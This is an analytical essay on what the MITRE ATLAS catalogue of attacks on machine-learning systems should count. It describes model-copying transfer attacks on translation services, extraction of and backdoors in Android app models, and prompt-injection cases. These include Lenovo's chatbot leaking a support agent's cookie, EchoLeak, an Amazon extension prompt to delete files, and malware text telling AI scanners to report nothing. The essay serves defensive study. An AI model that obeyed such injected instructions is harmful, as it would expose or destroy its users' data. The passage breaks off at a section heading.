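The case for leaving ordinary break-ins out of the catalogue can be set out as an argument:

1. A category in a threat catalogue should tell defenders what to repair.
2. Attacks through ordinary flaws need ordinary repairs.
3. General security catalogues already describe those flaws and repairs.
4. So a catalogue of attacks on machine learning should include only attacks that exploit learned behaviour.

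The second premise fits Clearview and ShadowRay well. Clearview needed to close its registration page, and the owners of Ray clusters needed to block unauthorized access. Retraining a model in response to either attack would have been expensive and left the company vulnerable.

ShadowRay also supports the third premise. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in the general ATT&CK catalogue, describes a campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 against education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceutical and other organisations. MITRE maps it to standard techniques, such as exploiting a public-facing server. A security team that follows ATT&CK therefore has what it needs to stop the attack without reading ATLAS.

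Including such cases also makes ATLAS entries a less reliable measure of how often attackers fool models, because anyone who counts them will get too high a number if they include leaked repositories and stolen computing time. This is much less of a problem if each entry states clearly how the attack was connected to the model, but a total alone will not show that connection.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because people use catalogues to decide what to worry about and whom to involve, as well as to guide repairs. An engineer who trains models and has never opened ATT&CK may learn about exposed clusters only from ATLAS. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. They show that ordinary flaws don't need a *new* category, but a catalogue could still include those flaws by borrowing the existing category from ATT&CK, as ATLAS has done from the start.

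### The broad view

The case for counting attacks that don't target the machine-learning component is that attackers take the easiest path, whichever part of a system is learned. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Altering the medical record takes considerably less effort than altering a scan to fool a model without anyone noticing. Malware authors likewise have cheap tools for disguising their files and don't need to study a detector. A defender who prepared only for statistical attacks would be unprepared for the methods attackers have more reason to use.

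The broad view also holds that damage to a model is the same however the attacker caused it. A model with altered weights will misclassify its inputs whether someone poisoned its training data or overwrote a file on an open server. The overwritten file may even be harder to deal with than an altered hand-written program, because a programmer can read changed code and see what it does, but can't do that with millions of changed numbers.

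Theft matters for a similar reason. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge. An ordinary leak can supply the missing knowledge. This is a good reply to the narrow view's second premise. The owner can close the leak quickly, but the thief still has the weights and can keep searching them for mistakes until the owner replaces the model.

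These arguments are strongest where someone reached the data, weights or inputs, and much weaker where the attack was on software that merely hosts a model. Mining cryptocurrency on a Ray cluster may slow a model down, but it doesn't alter or expose it. Supporters of the broad view have to argue instead that counting such attacks is useful, because people who run AI clusters should hear about them. That may be true, although the number of exposed Ray servers rose sharply after MITRE published the case in ATLAS. The rise doesn't prove that the warning failed, since Ray's use may also have grown, but there is no sign that it worked.

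### Attacks on models with repairs elsewhere

The narrow view depends on the assumption that the kind of repair matches the kind of attack, which Raff and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They argue that most companies should look for protection outside the model before buying a *robust* model, which attackers cannot reliably push into a chosen behaviour. Robust models can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary ones, and are usually less accurate on normal inputs.

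Researchers reviewed eight supposed real-world attacks, mostly from ATLAS. They left out ATLAS entries for which they found no further detailed source and attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, and they added some well-known cases from elsewhere. They counted an attack as "real-world" if it happened outside academia, with malicious intent, and against an organisation that didn't want it. The cases often didn't meet this definition.

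| Case | What limited the risk, in their view | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | Researchers disclosed it and the vendor responded | A robust model |
| Clearview leak | Researchers disclosed it and the company responded | Original data kept offline, a marked working copy, less detailed answers, and a robust model |
| Copying of translation services | Academic work; copying every language pair would be a huge effort | None needed |
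| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic work; the patch attracts attention | Cropping out the patch, or a variable threshold |
| Proofpoint evasion | Disclosed; other parts of the filter still worked | None needed |
| Chinese tax fraud | Defences outside machine learning were available | Fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google results | No limit listed | None needed |
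| Fooling a voice-verification system | Academic work; it needed a known room and fixed distances | Accepting only registered devices |

Of the eight cases, only Cylance and Clearview have remedies that include a robust model. The tax fraud is the only case in which criminals clearly made money, and Raff and colleagues would have dealt with it by changing how people prove their identity. This is sensible advice for a tax office. Registration in person looks like the stronger suggestion, because fingerprints sent through a phone that the attacker controls might be open to a similar trick.

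Eight cases, chosen partly for their fame, can't establish how often a repair outside the model is enough. None of them involves prompt injection, which has since become a large part of ATLAS. Like MITRE but unlike Skylight, Raff and colleagues describe the Cylance attack as working through the approved list. Their remedy makes more sense on Skylight's account, because a robust main model would be little use if a separate list could overrule it.

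They support their advice with a formula for when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a mistake that an attacker causes costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. The expected cost per prediction is then:

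- Normal model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this reduces to z = pA. In the paper's example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. The acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or 0.95 of a percentage point, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The paper's printed general equation is missing a z, but the example is correct.

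The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. A borrower approved by mistake may still repay the bank, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an attacker's success costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to about 8.7 points, and a robust model that is only 86.3% accurate breaks even. The same formula could therefore support a bank's decision to buy the robust model.

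Training costs, by contrast, weaken the case for the robust model. Let D be its extra cost per prediction. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, a mistake must cost at least D / (pA − z) for the robust model to be worth buying. In the example above, if robustness lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, that minimum is about 222 times D. If it lowers accuracy by 0.95 of a point or more, the model isn't worth buying however much a mistake costs, though this too holds only if both kinds of mistake cost the same.

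The best part of a system to repair can differ from the part the attacker exploited. A camera hijack may fool a learned check, yet the best repair may be to require registration in person. Clearview's leak exploited no learned behaviour, yet Raff and colleagues recommend a robust model as a second line of defence, because others might have taken the data. If editors sorted attacks strictly by where the repair belongs, as the narrow view's first premise suggests, they would have to remove several clear cases of evasion from the catalogue and might have to keep Clearview. Supporters of the narrow view would do better to base it on how an attack works.

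Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest path. They already recommend work on robustness for governments, financial institutions and companies that supply models to others. The broad view's argument that attackers take the easiest path therefore depends on present conditions, and would support more emphasis on protecting the model once ordinary security weaknesses had been fixed.

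### What remains in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts. MITRE's Cylance entry, revised in March 2026, still attributes the bypass to the overriding component, which contradicts the Skylight researchers' own report. An editor could settle this by testing the main model's score separately from the final verdict, as Skylight did.

Other disagreements are about the purpose of an entry. In the Clearview, ShadowRay and container cases, the steps that would change a model's behaviour are ones an attacker could have taken. Someone who wants to warn defenders has good reason to include these steps, but a person compiling a record of attacks does not, and would want them clearly separated from what happened.

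A middle position would count an attack if the attacker obtained or changed something specific to the model, such as its weights, training data or inputs. This would include the camera hijack and the downloaded models in the container case, and exclude cryptocurrency mining. The Clearview case would depend on whether the videos were training data. But victims often lack the evidence needed to apply this rule. The owner of a hijacked Ray cluster may find the mining program but never learn whether the intruder also copied a model.

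## Whether the target was a deployed system

In 2020, contributors to the matrix were asked for attacks on a "production, commercial ML system". MITRE contrasted such attacks with earlier ones in controlled academic settings. It was concerned about attacks on production systems because these systems learn from personal data, make critical decisions with little oversight, and have few logs or alerts that would reveal an attack.

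This requirement therefore seems meant to keep out laboratory attacks on models that nobody relied on. It excludes most academic work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, which are standard public tests.

But many targets fall somewhere between a benchmark and a live service. The table orders them by their distance from real use.

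| Target | What the attacker works on | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark model | A model trained on a public dataset | Any user, and all the software around the model |
| Copy of a deployed model | A stand-in that behaves similarly | The original's parameters and surrounding software |
| Model taken out of an app | The original model file | The app's own handling of inputs and outputs |
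| Vendor's test account | The vendor's software, with the attacker as its only user | Customers' settings and data |
| Live service | The system that customers use | Nothing, on the day of the test |

Catalogue entries can obscure these differences. The website PromptRiskDB republishes ATLAS records, including *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*. In that record, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a model on data similar to their production model's, got similar performance, and attacked the new model. The record nevertheless lists the company's malware detection system as the target. An editor applying the 2020 condition would need to know whether anyone had tried the same inputs on the real detector.

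### GPT-2 and the Azure service

Of the early entries, the one on GPT-2 is the furthest from a deployed system. According to PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication*, OpenAI first released a smaller version of the language model, with a technical description, because it feared that people would use the full version for spam and fake news. Researchers at Brown University collected data like OpenAI's, then changed the training objective of another public model, Grover, to match GPT-2's and trained Grover on that data.

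None of these steps involved a system OpenAI was running, although AVID (2023) classifies the case as "model theft". The case is still a useful warning that withholding a model offers limited protection once its maker has described how to build it.

In the Azure case, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal service. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the testers checked that the inputs they had prepared offline worked "on the production system" before using them in the attack. The target was a system in use, but not one that Microsoft sold.

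The best reason for requiring a "commercial" system is probably that outsiders can test a product that is on sale. Nobody outside Microsoft can repeat the Azure attack, and the entry cites no published source. But that concerns the strength of the evidence, not whether the system was deployed. People who depended on the internal service would have been just as badly affected as paying customers, so whether a system is in use seems a better test than whether it is sold. MITRE ATLAS has since loosened the condition, and the middle level of its evidence scale now requires only a test on "a realistic AI-enabled system".

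### From a copy to the live service

An attacker who builds a copy can inspect its parameters and try as many inputs as they like without appearing in anyone's logs. The attacker then sends only the most promising inputs to the original. The method relies on *transfer*, in which an input made to fool one model also fools another. This may happen when the models were trained on similar data, because they tend to share some mistakes.

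The Berkeley attack on translation services is the best-documented early example. As Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, describe it, the attack on English-to-German translation had four steps:

1. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and collected the German translations.
2. They trained a copy of each service on the resulting pairs of sentences.
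3. They used the copy's parameters to estimate which change of word would push the translation furthest towards a chosen mistake, made the change, and repeated this until the copy made the mistake.
4. They gave the altered sentences to the live service.

The copies translated well. On a standard 0-to-100 scale of how closely a translation matches a human one, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy scored 32.4. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

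In one test on 200 sentences, the attack was meant to turn a word in each translation into its opposite. The last column below shows the percentage of all 200 sentences for which the attack worked on the live service, calculated by multiplying the first two percentages.

| Service | Sentences that fooled the copy | Of these, also fooled the live service | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
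| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77% | 23% | 18% |

The attack almost always worked on the copies but usually failed on the live services, so an editor who saw only the results on the copies would overestimate its success. The failures matter less to an attacker who can prepare hundreds of sentences and needs only one to work. Some successful attacks caused serious mistakes. When the researchers changed 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help, Google gave the temperature as 22°C.

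Wallace and colleagues also tested whether they needed the copies. They made misleading sentences with an ordinary translation model trained on public data, and 8.8% of these worked against Google, about half the rate they got with a copy. So copying the service helped considerably, but some of the attacks transferred simply because translation models resemble one another.

The attack on Proofpoint followed the same plan, but the researchers, from Silent Break Security, had better information. Proofpoint's email headers gave them numerical scores, while the translation services had returned only text. The product scored each word and labelled an email as spam if the total was too low (AVID, 2023), so the researchers could use their copy to look for wording that raised the total. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes the final step, getting malicious emails past the real product, as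 bypassing "the live system". The flaw also has its own vulnerability record.

Both attacks began on copies, but they meet the deployment condition because the researchers then tested the originals. If the Berkeley group had stopped after fooling its copies, it would not have attacked a deployed system, however impressive its results. The summary of the Palo Alto Networks entry describes no such test of the original.

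### Models inside released apps

Many phone apps contain their machine-learning model, so an attacker can download the app and extract it. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found that many app developers had adapted public models. The researchers looked for a similar public model for each of 10 Android apps and used it to make misleading inputs. Their attacks succeeded against all 10 apps.

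A sample of 10 is too small to show how common the weakness was. For *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 62,583 apps from Google Play and other app stores between May 2020 and October 2021. Of these, 568 contained a total of 960 models, but only 245 of the models were distinct because developers had often used the same ones.

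The researchers' tool recognised unprotected models by their file format and copied them. If an app had encrypted its model, the tool ran the app until the app decrypted the model, then copied the model from memory. Some models would not run outside their apps, so the tool sent inputs through the app's functions and read the outputs. It also analysed the app's code to find out how the app prepared an image for the model and what each output meant.

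For each model, the tool selected 50 images per category and tried up to nine methods of altering them. The researchers considered a model defeated if any one method fooled it on at least 80% of the images.

| How they reached the model | Models | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Copied out and attacked directly | 21 | 16 |
| Copied out, with inputs adapted to the app | 156 | 80 |
| Copied from memory | 27 | 7 |
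| Queried inside the running app | 41 | 13 |
| Total | 245 | 116 (47%) |

Standard methods alone defeated only the 16 models in the first row, 6.5% of the total. The other 100 successes required working out how the app used its model. The 47% figure may be too low, because Deng and colleagues say they tested only image models, but their total seems to include sound and text models.

The researchers report checking their altered inputs by watching the apps run on a Google Pixel 2 phone. They also compared the outputs of models extracted from the apps with those of the originals, and the two agreed closely in 98.55% of cases. But they carried out most of the attacks on extracted models. They defeated 32% of the models they attacked inside running apps, compared with 50% of those they attacked outside. The models that had to stay inside their apps were also better protected, and the researchers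 had to attack them without seeing their parameters, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the apps' surrounding code stopped the attacks.

One of the in-app tests used Nexar, a dashboard-camera app with about a million downloads that recognises traffic lights. The researchers trained a copy on 50,000 outputs from the app's model and made 10 misleading images, eight of which also fooled the original. They suggest that an attacker could put such an image on the back of a car to mislead the driver behind. That would be a much harder test, because the image would have to work as the distance and light changed.

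They reported problems to the affected companies and received one confirmation, which covered weaknesses in how the apps protected their models but none of the misleading images.

#### Backdoors

The ATLAS case on mobile apps used a different method. The researchers gave an existing model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. They did this by adding a small trigger detector and a switch. When the detector found the trigger, the switch replaced the model's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise, it left the answer unchanged.

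The attack needed no retraining and no knowledge of how the original model worked. On samples collected from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The change added less than two milliseconds of delay and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%, so a user would be unlikely to notice it.

MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), an update notice, lists the case among that month's additions to ATLAS. AVID (2023) reports 54 vulnerable apps, with uses including face authentication, parental control and financial services. Here "vulnerable" means that the researchers could alter the model. To harm anyone, an attacker would also have to get the altered app onto the victim's phone. Apps can make such an attack harder by checking whether their model has been replaced, though Deng and colleagues found only three such cases in their own collection.

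The apps in these studies were deployed, but the researchers attacked their own downloaded copies and put no other user at risk. An entry could fairly describe this as an attack on released software, as long as it doesn't imply that the attack reached the app's users. Such research has continued. *MalModel* (2025), which studies hiding malicious software inside app models, reports success against 41% of the apps with on-device models.

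### Apps built on language models

More recent entries mostly concern apps that pass text to a language model and act on its answer. Developers often build them with a framework, a toolkit that connects the model to databases and other programs. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) lists LLMSmith, a study that found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. Each flaw could let an attacker run their own code on the machine hosting the app.

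A framework is not a deployed system, because a developer may use it without the faulty part or restrict what it can do. The researchers therefore found apps on the public internet that used the frameworks and showed that prompt injection could exploit the flaws in those apps. MITRE's summary doesn't give the number of apps tested or of vendors that confirmed the flaws, so it shows that some deployed apps were vulnerable but not what proportion.

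The assistant OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot, is harder to classify because its users run it on their own devices and there is no central service to attack. A researcher can install the whole program and attack that installation. This is a better test than attacking a copied model because it includes all the surrounding software, but the researcher's settings may differ from those of ordinary users.

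In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of ClawdBot control panels exposed to the internet, some with no authentication, and obtained credentials for other services from them. He also published a poisoned add-on that made the assistant contact his server. Sixteen users downloaded and ran it within eight hours, and he used his access only to warn them. MITRE classes both cases as exercises, but unlike the Android studies, they reached assistants that other people were using.

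Tests on finished products can also reveal safeguards that tests of the model alone would miss. Backslash Security showed that a malicious web page could make the coding assistant Cursor prepare a command that would send out the user's credentials. Cursor asked the user for approval before running it, so a careful user could have stopped the attack.

### What a copy cannot show

Software that prepares a model's input can defeat an attack that works on the model alone. Shrinking a photograph, for example, may remove the small changes the attack depends on. Attackers can also exploit this software. *Beyond the Model* (2023) proposes attacks on the way Android apps prepare data for their models, and notes that earlier work concentrated on the models themselves. Testing an extracted model can therefore miss some dangers and exaggerate others.

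A live system may also contain other filters. Gmail, for example, uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and choose a specialised malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how a misleading file can reach the wrong scanner. Google has published Magika, so the researchers could work with the exact model instead of building an approximate copy.

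Researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malware file, and they also got malware through Gmail. But the 90% figure doesn't measure how often malware got through, because when Magika sends a dangerous file to an unsuitable scanner, that scanner may still recognise it. Even with a perfect copy of one component, researchers have to test the whole system to find out how often the attack succeeds.

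Rate limits are another possible obstacle. Deng and colleagues set no limit on their queries to the apps' models, but an online provider can charge for queries, slow them down or block an account. These measures don't always prevent heavy querying, since the Berkeley group got millions of translations from commercial services. An entry should give the number of queries so that readers can judge whether a provider would have allowed them.

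Finally, the service may change. Wallace and colleagues state that their examples worked as of April 2020, but they may not work on the same services today. In Gmail's case, Google's engineers helped deploy a defence, after which an attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. An entry about a deployed system needs a date, and preferably a version number, because the version tested may no longer be deployed.

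### Permission and disclosure

The 2020 conditions on permission and responsible disclosure also affect which attacks on deployed systems appear in the catalogue, and when. Giving the vendor time to repair a weakness protects users, but the catalogue may then describe the weakness only after the vendor has fixed it. The Berkeley group contacted all three translation companies, offered them a defence, and deleted its copies and data, so nobody can re-examine the copies it attacked.

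Outsiders can rarely tell when a lack of permission has kept an attack off a published list, but one early case may be an example. The draft of MITRE's 2020 page included an exercise by Bosch on one of its internal devices. The testers fed artificial data to a sensor, used the responses to extract the model, and then fooled the device with inputs developed on the copy. The published page omits the exercise without explanation. Bosch may have withdrawn permission, or the editors may have decided that an internal device was not a commercial system, although they kept the entry on Microsoft's internal service.

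Getting permission can also mean publishing less detail. MITRE's entry on its own red team's attack identifies the target only as "a commercial face identification service" and cites no source. Without the vendor's name, readers can't ask whether the target was the live service or find out whether the weakness still exists. The condition also favours companies that test their own products, because they can give themselves permission.

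A long gap between an attack and its entry in ATLAS may reflect when editors got round to adding it, rather than when it was disclosed. ATLAS added O'Reilly's poisoned add-on 11 days after the recorded date of the attack, but took 15 months to add a demonstration in which a PDF file made Anthropic's Claude, while operating a computer, delete the user's files.

The rule covers permission to share an attack but not to carry it out. Microsoft's testers had their employer's consent, while the 16 people who ran O'Reilly's add-on presumably didn't know they were taking part in a test. If the rule required consent from everyone affected, the catalogue would exclude such experiments and lose some of its most direct evidence about systems in use.

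## Whether the attack worked

The 2020 conditions required an attack to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, so an attempt that achieved nothing would not have qualified. But "the attack worked" can mean that the model gave a wrong output, that the whole system then did the wrong thing, or that someone was harmed, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the next.

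### From output error to harm

An attack on Lena, Lenovo's customer-support chatbot, went through the first two stages. According to MITRE, researchers at the news site Cybernews sent Lena a harmless-looking product question with an instruction to include certain web code in the answer. The chatbot complied, which was an output error, and the software saved the answer in the chat history. The researchers then asked for a human. When a support agent opened the chat, the agent's browser ran the code and sent the researchers the agent's session cookie, a token that keeps a user logged in. This was a system effect that breached confidentiality. Harm remained possible, because someone with a valid cookie might have logged in as the agent and read customers' conversations.

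If Lenovo's software had removed the code before displaying the answer, the model would have made the same mistake without any consequence.

The table gives an example for each security property. The one for availability is adapted from Microsoft's guidance on threats to machine learning.

| Property | Output error | System effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A phishing detector scores a fake bank page as harmless | The browser opens the page without a warning | A visitor enters a password and loses money |
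| Confidentiality | An assistant puts private data into a web link | The software opens the link, which sends the data to the attacker | The attacker blackmails the data's owner |
| Availability | Trolls get a moderation model to treat an ordinary name as abuse | The site bans users who have that name | They lose access to their accounts |

In the availability example, a classification error causes a loss of service. An editor who looked only at the error would file the attack under integrity and miss that users were locked out.

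Extraction doesn't fit this scheme well, because every output may be correct. MITRE lists campaigns in which, according to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from its model Claude. The companies evidently got their answers, but it is harder to say whether the copying worked. That depends on how much Claude's answers improved their models, which the number of queries doesn't measure.

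ATLAS also includes failed attacks and labels them "incidents" like any other. In 2025, Check Point Research found a malware prototype, Skynet, containing text that instructed any language model inspecting it to report no malware. The text had no effect on the models the researchers tested, though its author may have been targeting others. A month later, someone planted a prompt in an Amazon coding extension to make an AI agent delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with the malicious code, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.

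A strict reading of the 2020 conditions excludes Skynet, since nobody has shown that it compromised anything. The Amazon case comes closer to meeting them. The agent never ran, so there was no output error, but the attacker altered software that Amazon sent to its customers, which is a breach of integrity. Both cases seem worth recording as warnings, as long as readers can see at once that the attacks failed.

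### What would have happened anyway

Models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Suppose a detector misses 2% of ordinary phishing pages. A researcher alters 200 phishing pages, and 30 of them get through. The detector would have missed about 0.02 × 200 = 4 of them anyway, so the alteration plausibly explains about 26.

The correction is small here, but it matters a lot when there are few successes. If only 7 pages had got through, the alteration would explain about 3, and even those might be luck, because a detector with a 2% miss rate lets through 7 or more of 200 ordinary pages about 11% of the time. A researcher who tries 50 pages and publishes the one that got through has shown even less, because the same detector would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of 50 unaltered pages.

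This calculation assumes that the 2% rate applies to the pages the researcher chose. If those pages were unusually difficult and the detector misses 10% of such pages, about 20 of the 30 successes would be ordinary misses. The rate can also go out of date. Apruzzese and colleagues note that models tend to perform worse over time as the data changes, sometimes for reasons outside any attacker's control.

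A better test uses the same inputs before and after the alteration and counts only those that the detector caught the first time. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks did something similar in another of MITRE's entries. Some malware generates long lists of domain names through which it can contact its operator. The researchers tested a public detector on names from 64 malware families and found 16 families for which it had more than 70% accuracy. After they inserted one string into the names, the detection rate fell below 25% for all 16, so the string seems to account for a drop of at least 45 percentage points. The detector already did worse on the other 48 families, so a miss there would have been weaker evidence that the string worked.

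Attacks on confidentiality need a baseline too. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. If half of the candidate records were in the training data, a coin toss gives the right answer half the time, and an attack that is right 55% of the time has revealed little. In a 2024 version of its severity classification, Microsoft counted such attacks only if the attacker could reach "sufficient" confidence or accuracy, but gave no figure.

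Reports of crimes rarely include the failed attempts. The ID.me fraud, in which a man wore a wig to match his forged licences, is a partial exception. MITRE records at least 180 false claims, of which the authorities approved "dozens". Many therefore seem to have failed, but the entry doesn't record at which stage, so the figures can't show how often the wig got past the face check.

### Attacks that work some of the time

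A language model can produce different answers to the same prompt, so an attack that succeeded once may fail on the next try even if nobody has changed anything.

Suppose a prompt injection works in 3 of 10 tries. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but with so few tries the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method gives a range of plausible rates. If p̂ is the observed share of successes, n is the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the range are:

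[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

An entry that gives a success rate should also give the number of tries, because a rate based on few tries is imprecise. For 3 successes in 10 tries, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 30 successes in 100 tries, it runs from about 22% to 40%. The entry should also state what the researchers varied, because ten runs of one prompt on one document can't show whether the prompt works on other documents.

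A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 30%, ten tries give a 97% chance. Even at 1%, 300 tries give a 95% chance. An attacker can also spread the tries over many victims. If a poisoned email works on 1% of assistants, sending it to 1,000 people should produce about ten victims. The attacker does much worse if the provider blocks the account after a few odd requests, or if the first victim raises the alarm.

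How much one success proves depends on how often the same thing happens without an attack. A phishing detector misses pages every day, so one more miss is weak evidence that an attack worked. But an email assistant is very unlikely to send its user's passwords to a stranger's server by accident. If it does this right after reading an instruction to, one well-documented case is good evidence that the attack worked, although it gives little idea of how often the attack would work again.

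### The VirusTotal case

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check. MITRE's entry *VirusTotal Poisoning* describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had made the samples from an original file using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code in different forms. Several vendors began to label these variants as part of the ransomware family, although most of the variants would not run.

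In the last step of the entry, the variants "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. The other steps don't establish this. They show that vendors applied a label, which could have happened in several ways:

- An existing model or hand-written signature recognised code that the variants shared with the original.
- One vendor copied the label from another.
- A vendor added the variants to its training data, and the retrained model learned to label them this way.

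The uploads would have changed a model only in the last case. The entry doesn't identify any vendor that trained on the variants, or any model that behaved differently afterwards.

Whether the labels were output errors depends on what they were supposed to mean. If a label meant that a file could do damage, it was a false alarm for any variant that would not run. But the label was correct about where the code came from, and a security company might reasonably want to flag a broken copy of ransomware.

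To find out whether the poisoning worked, a vendor could train one model with the variants and another without them, keep everything else the same, and test both on files that neither had seen. If the model trained on the variants missed more real ransomware or flagged more harmless programs, the poisoning would have caused the difference. Comparing the vendor's products before and after an update would be less convincing, because the vendor would probably have added other data at the same time. Even a clear difference would not show that customers' antivirus software had failed or that anyone had been harmed, and MITRE reports neither.

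MITRE lists no references for the case. AVID (2023) repeats MITRE's description, files the case under "Ingest Poisoning", and gives its class as "ATLAS Case Study", so it doesn't independently confirm that the attack worked.

Later experiments make the third explanation more plausible. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious patterns to harmless programs so that antivirus products would label them as malicious, and those labels could then poison malware classifiers trained on them. Their work supports the idea that attackers could reach a model through shared malware data, but it is not evidence of what any vendor did with the 2020 uploads. An accurate entry would describe the case as contamination of a shared source of malware samples, with an unknown effect on models.

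### Reproduction and vendor confirmation

Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws, through bug-bounty programmes, also have to decide whether an attack worked. They typically want steps that their own staff can follow. Microsoft, for example, asks for instructions that "consistently reproduce" the problem, an explanation of how an attacker could use it against another user, and a proof of concept, such as code, a crash report or a video. AI makes it harder to decide whether an attack worked. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to report and even to repair.

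Three current programmes set different standards. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for misuse and safety risks. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, covers its consumer assistant. Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, while a separate programme covers jailbreaks.

| Programme | Reproducibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|
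| OpenAI | At least 50% of the time, for text that hijacks a user's AI agent | A harmful action or a leak of sensitive information; for other harmful actions by agents, "plausible and material harm" |
| Microsoft | On the latest, fully patched version | A direct and demonstrable effect on customers' security |
| Anthropic | Steps detailed enough to reproduce the problem | A working proof of concept |

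Only OpenAI sets a minimum success rate, and its announcement doesn't specify the number of tries. The number matters for attacks near the 50% threshold. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed in fewer than five of ten tries about 38% of the time. The threshold may be a sensible way to decide which reports to pay for, but it would be a poor rule for a catalogue of attacks because it excludes an injection that works 10% of the time. An attacker who sent that injection to 1,000 people could expect about 100 victims.

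An attack can also work reliably on one request and fail on others. To win the top prize in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a single prompt had to get the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. Even ten successes out of ten give a 95% Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate, assuming the questions are a fair sample of what an attacker might ask.

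Microsoft's severity classification distinguishes output errors from system effects. In the 2024 version, a prompt injection that stole another user's data without any action by that user was "critical". If the attacker could only influence the model's output, Microsoft treated the case as a content issue and assessed it separately. For a critical flaw of this general type, Microsoft now pays up to $8,000 with a complete report and $800 without one.

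Logs let a company check a researcher's account. Microsoft asks for the ID of the conversation in which the attack took place. Anthropic requires researchers to use a recognisable email address and mark their requests with their username, so that its staff can investigate and confirm the report. In a programme that ran in February and March 2026, Microsoft also asked researchers to describe how they would have expected the system to behave. The answer would help catalogue editors too, because without it they can't tell whether an odd output was an error.

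These programmes can't offer direct proof of harm, because they forbid researchers to cause it. Anthropic tells them to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. OpenAI requires any "victim" accounts to be the researcher's own test accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. A successful report can therefore establish a system effect, but the harm can only be estimated.

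A vendor can sometimes provide evidence the researcher couldn't see, because it has records of other people's use. In the EchoLeak case, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email, even unopened, could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE number and fixed it, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it in the wild. How reassuring that is depends on how far back the logs went and whether such an attack would have stood out in them.

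Vendors also have an interest in whether an attack is judged to have worked. Amazon had good reason to announce that a syntax error had kept the code planted in its extension from running, but the code was public, so outsiders could check for the error themselves. Editors should give more weight to a vendor's statement when others can test it.

### Testing again after an update

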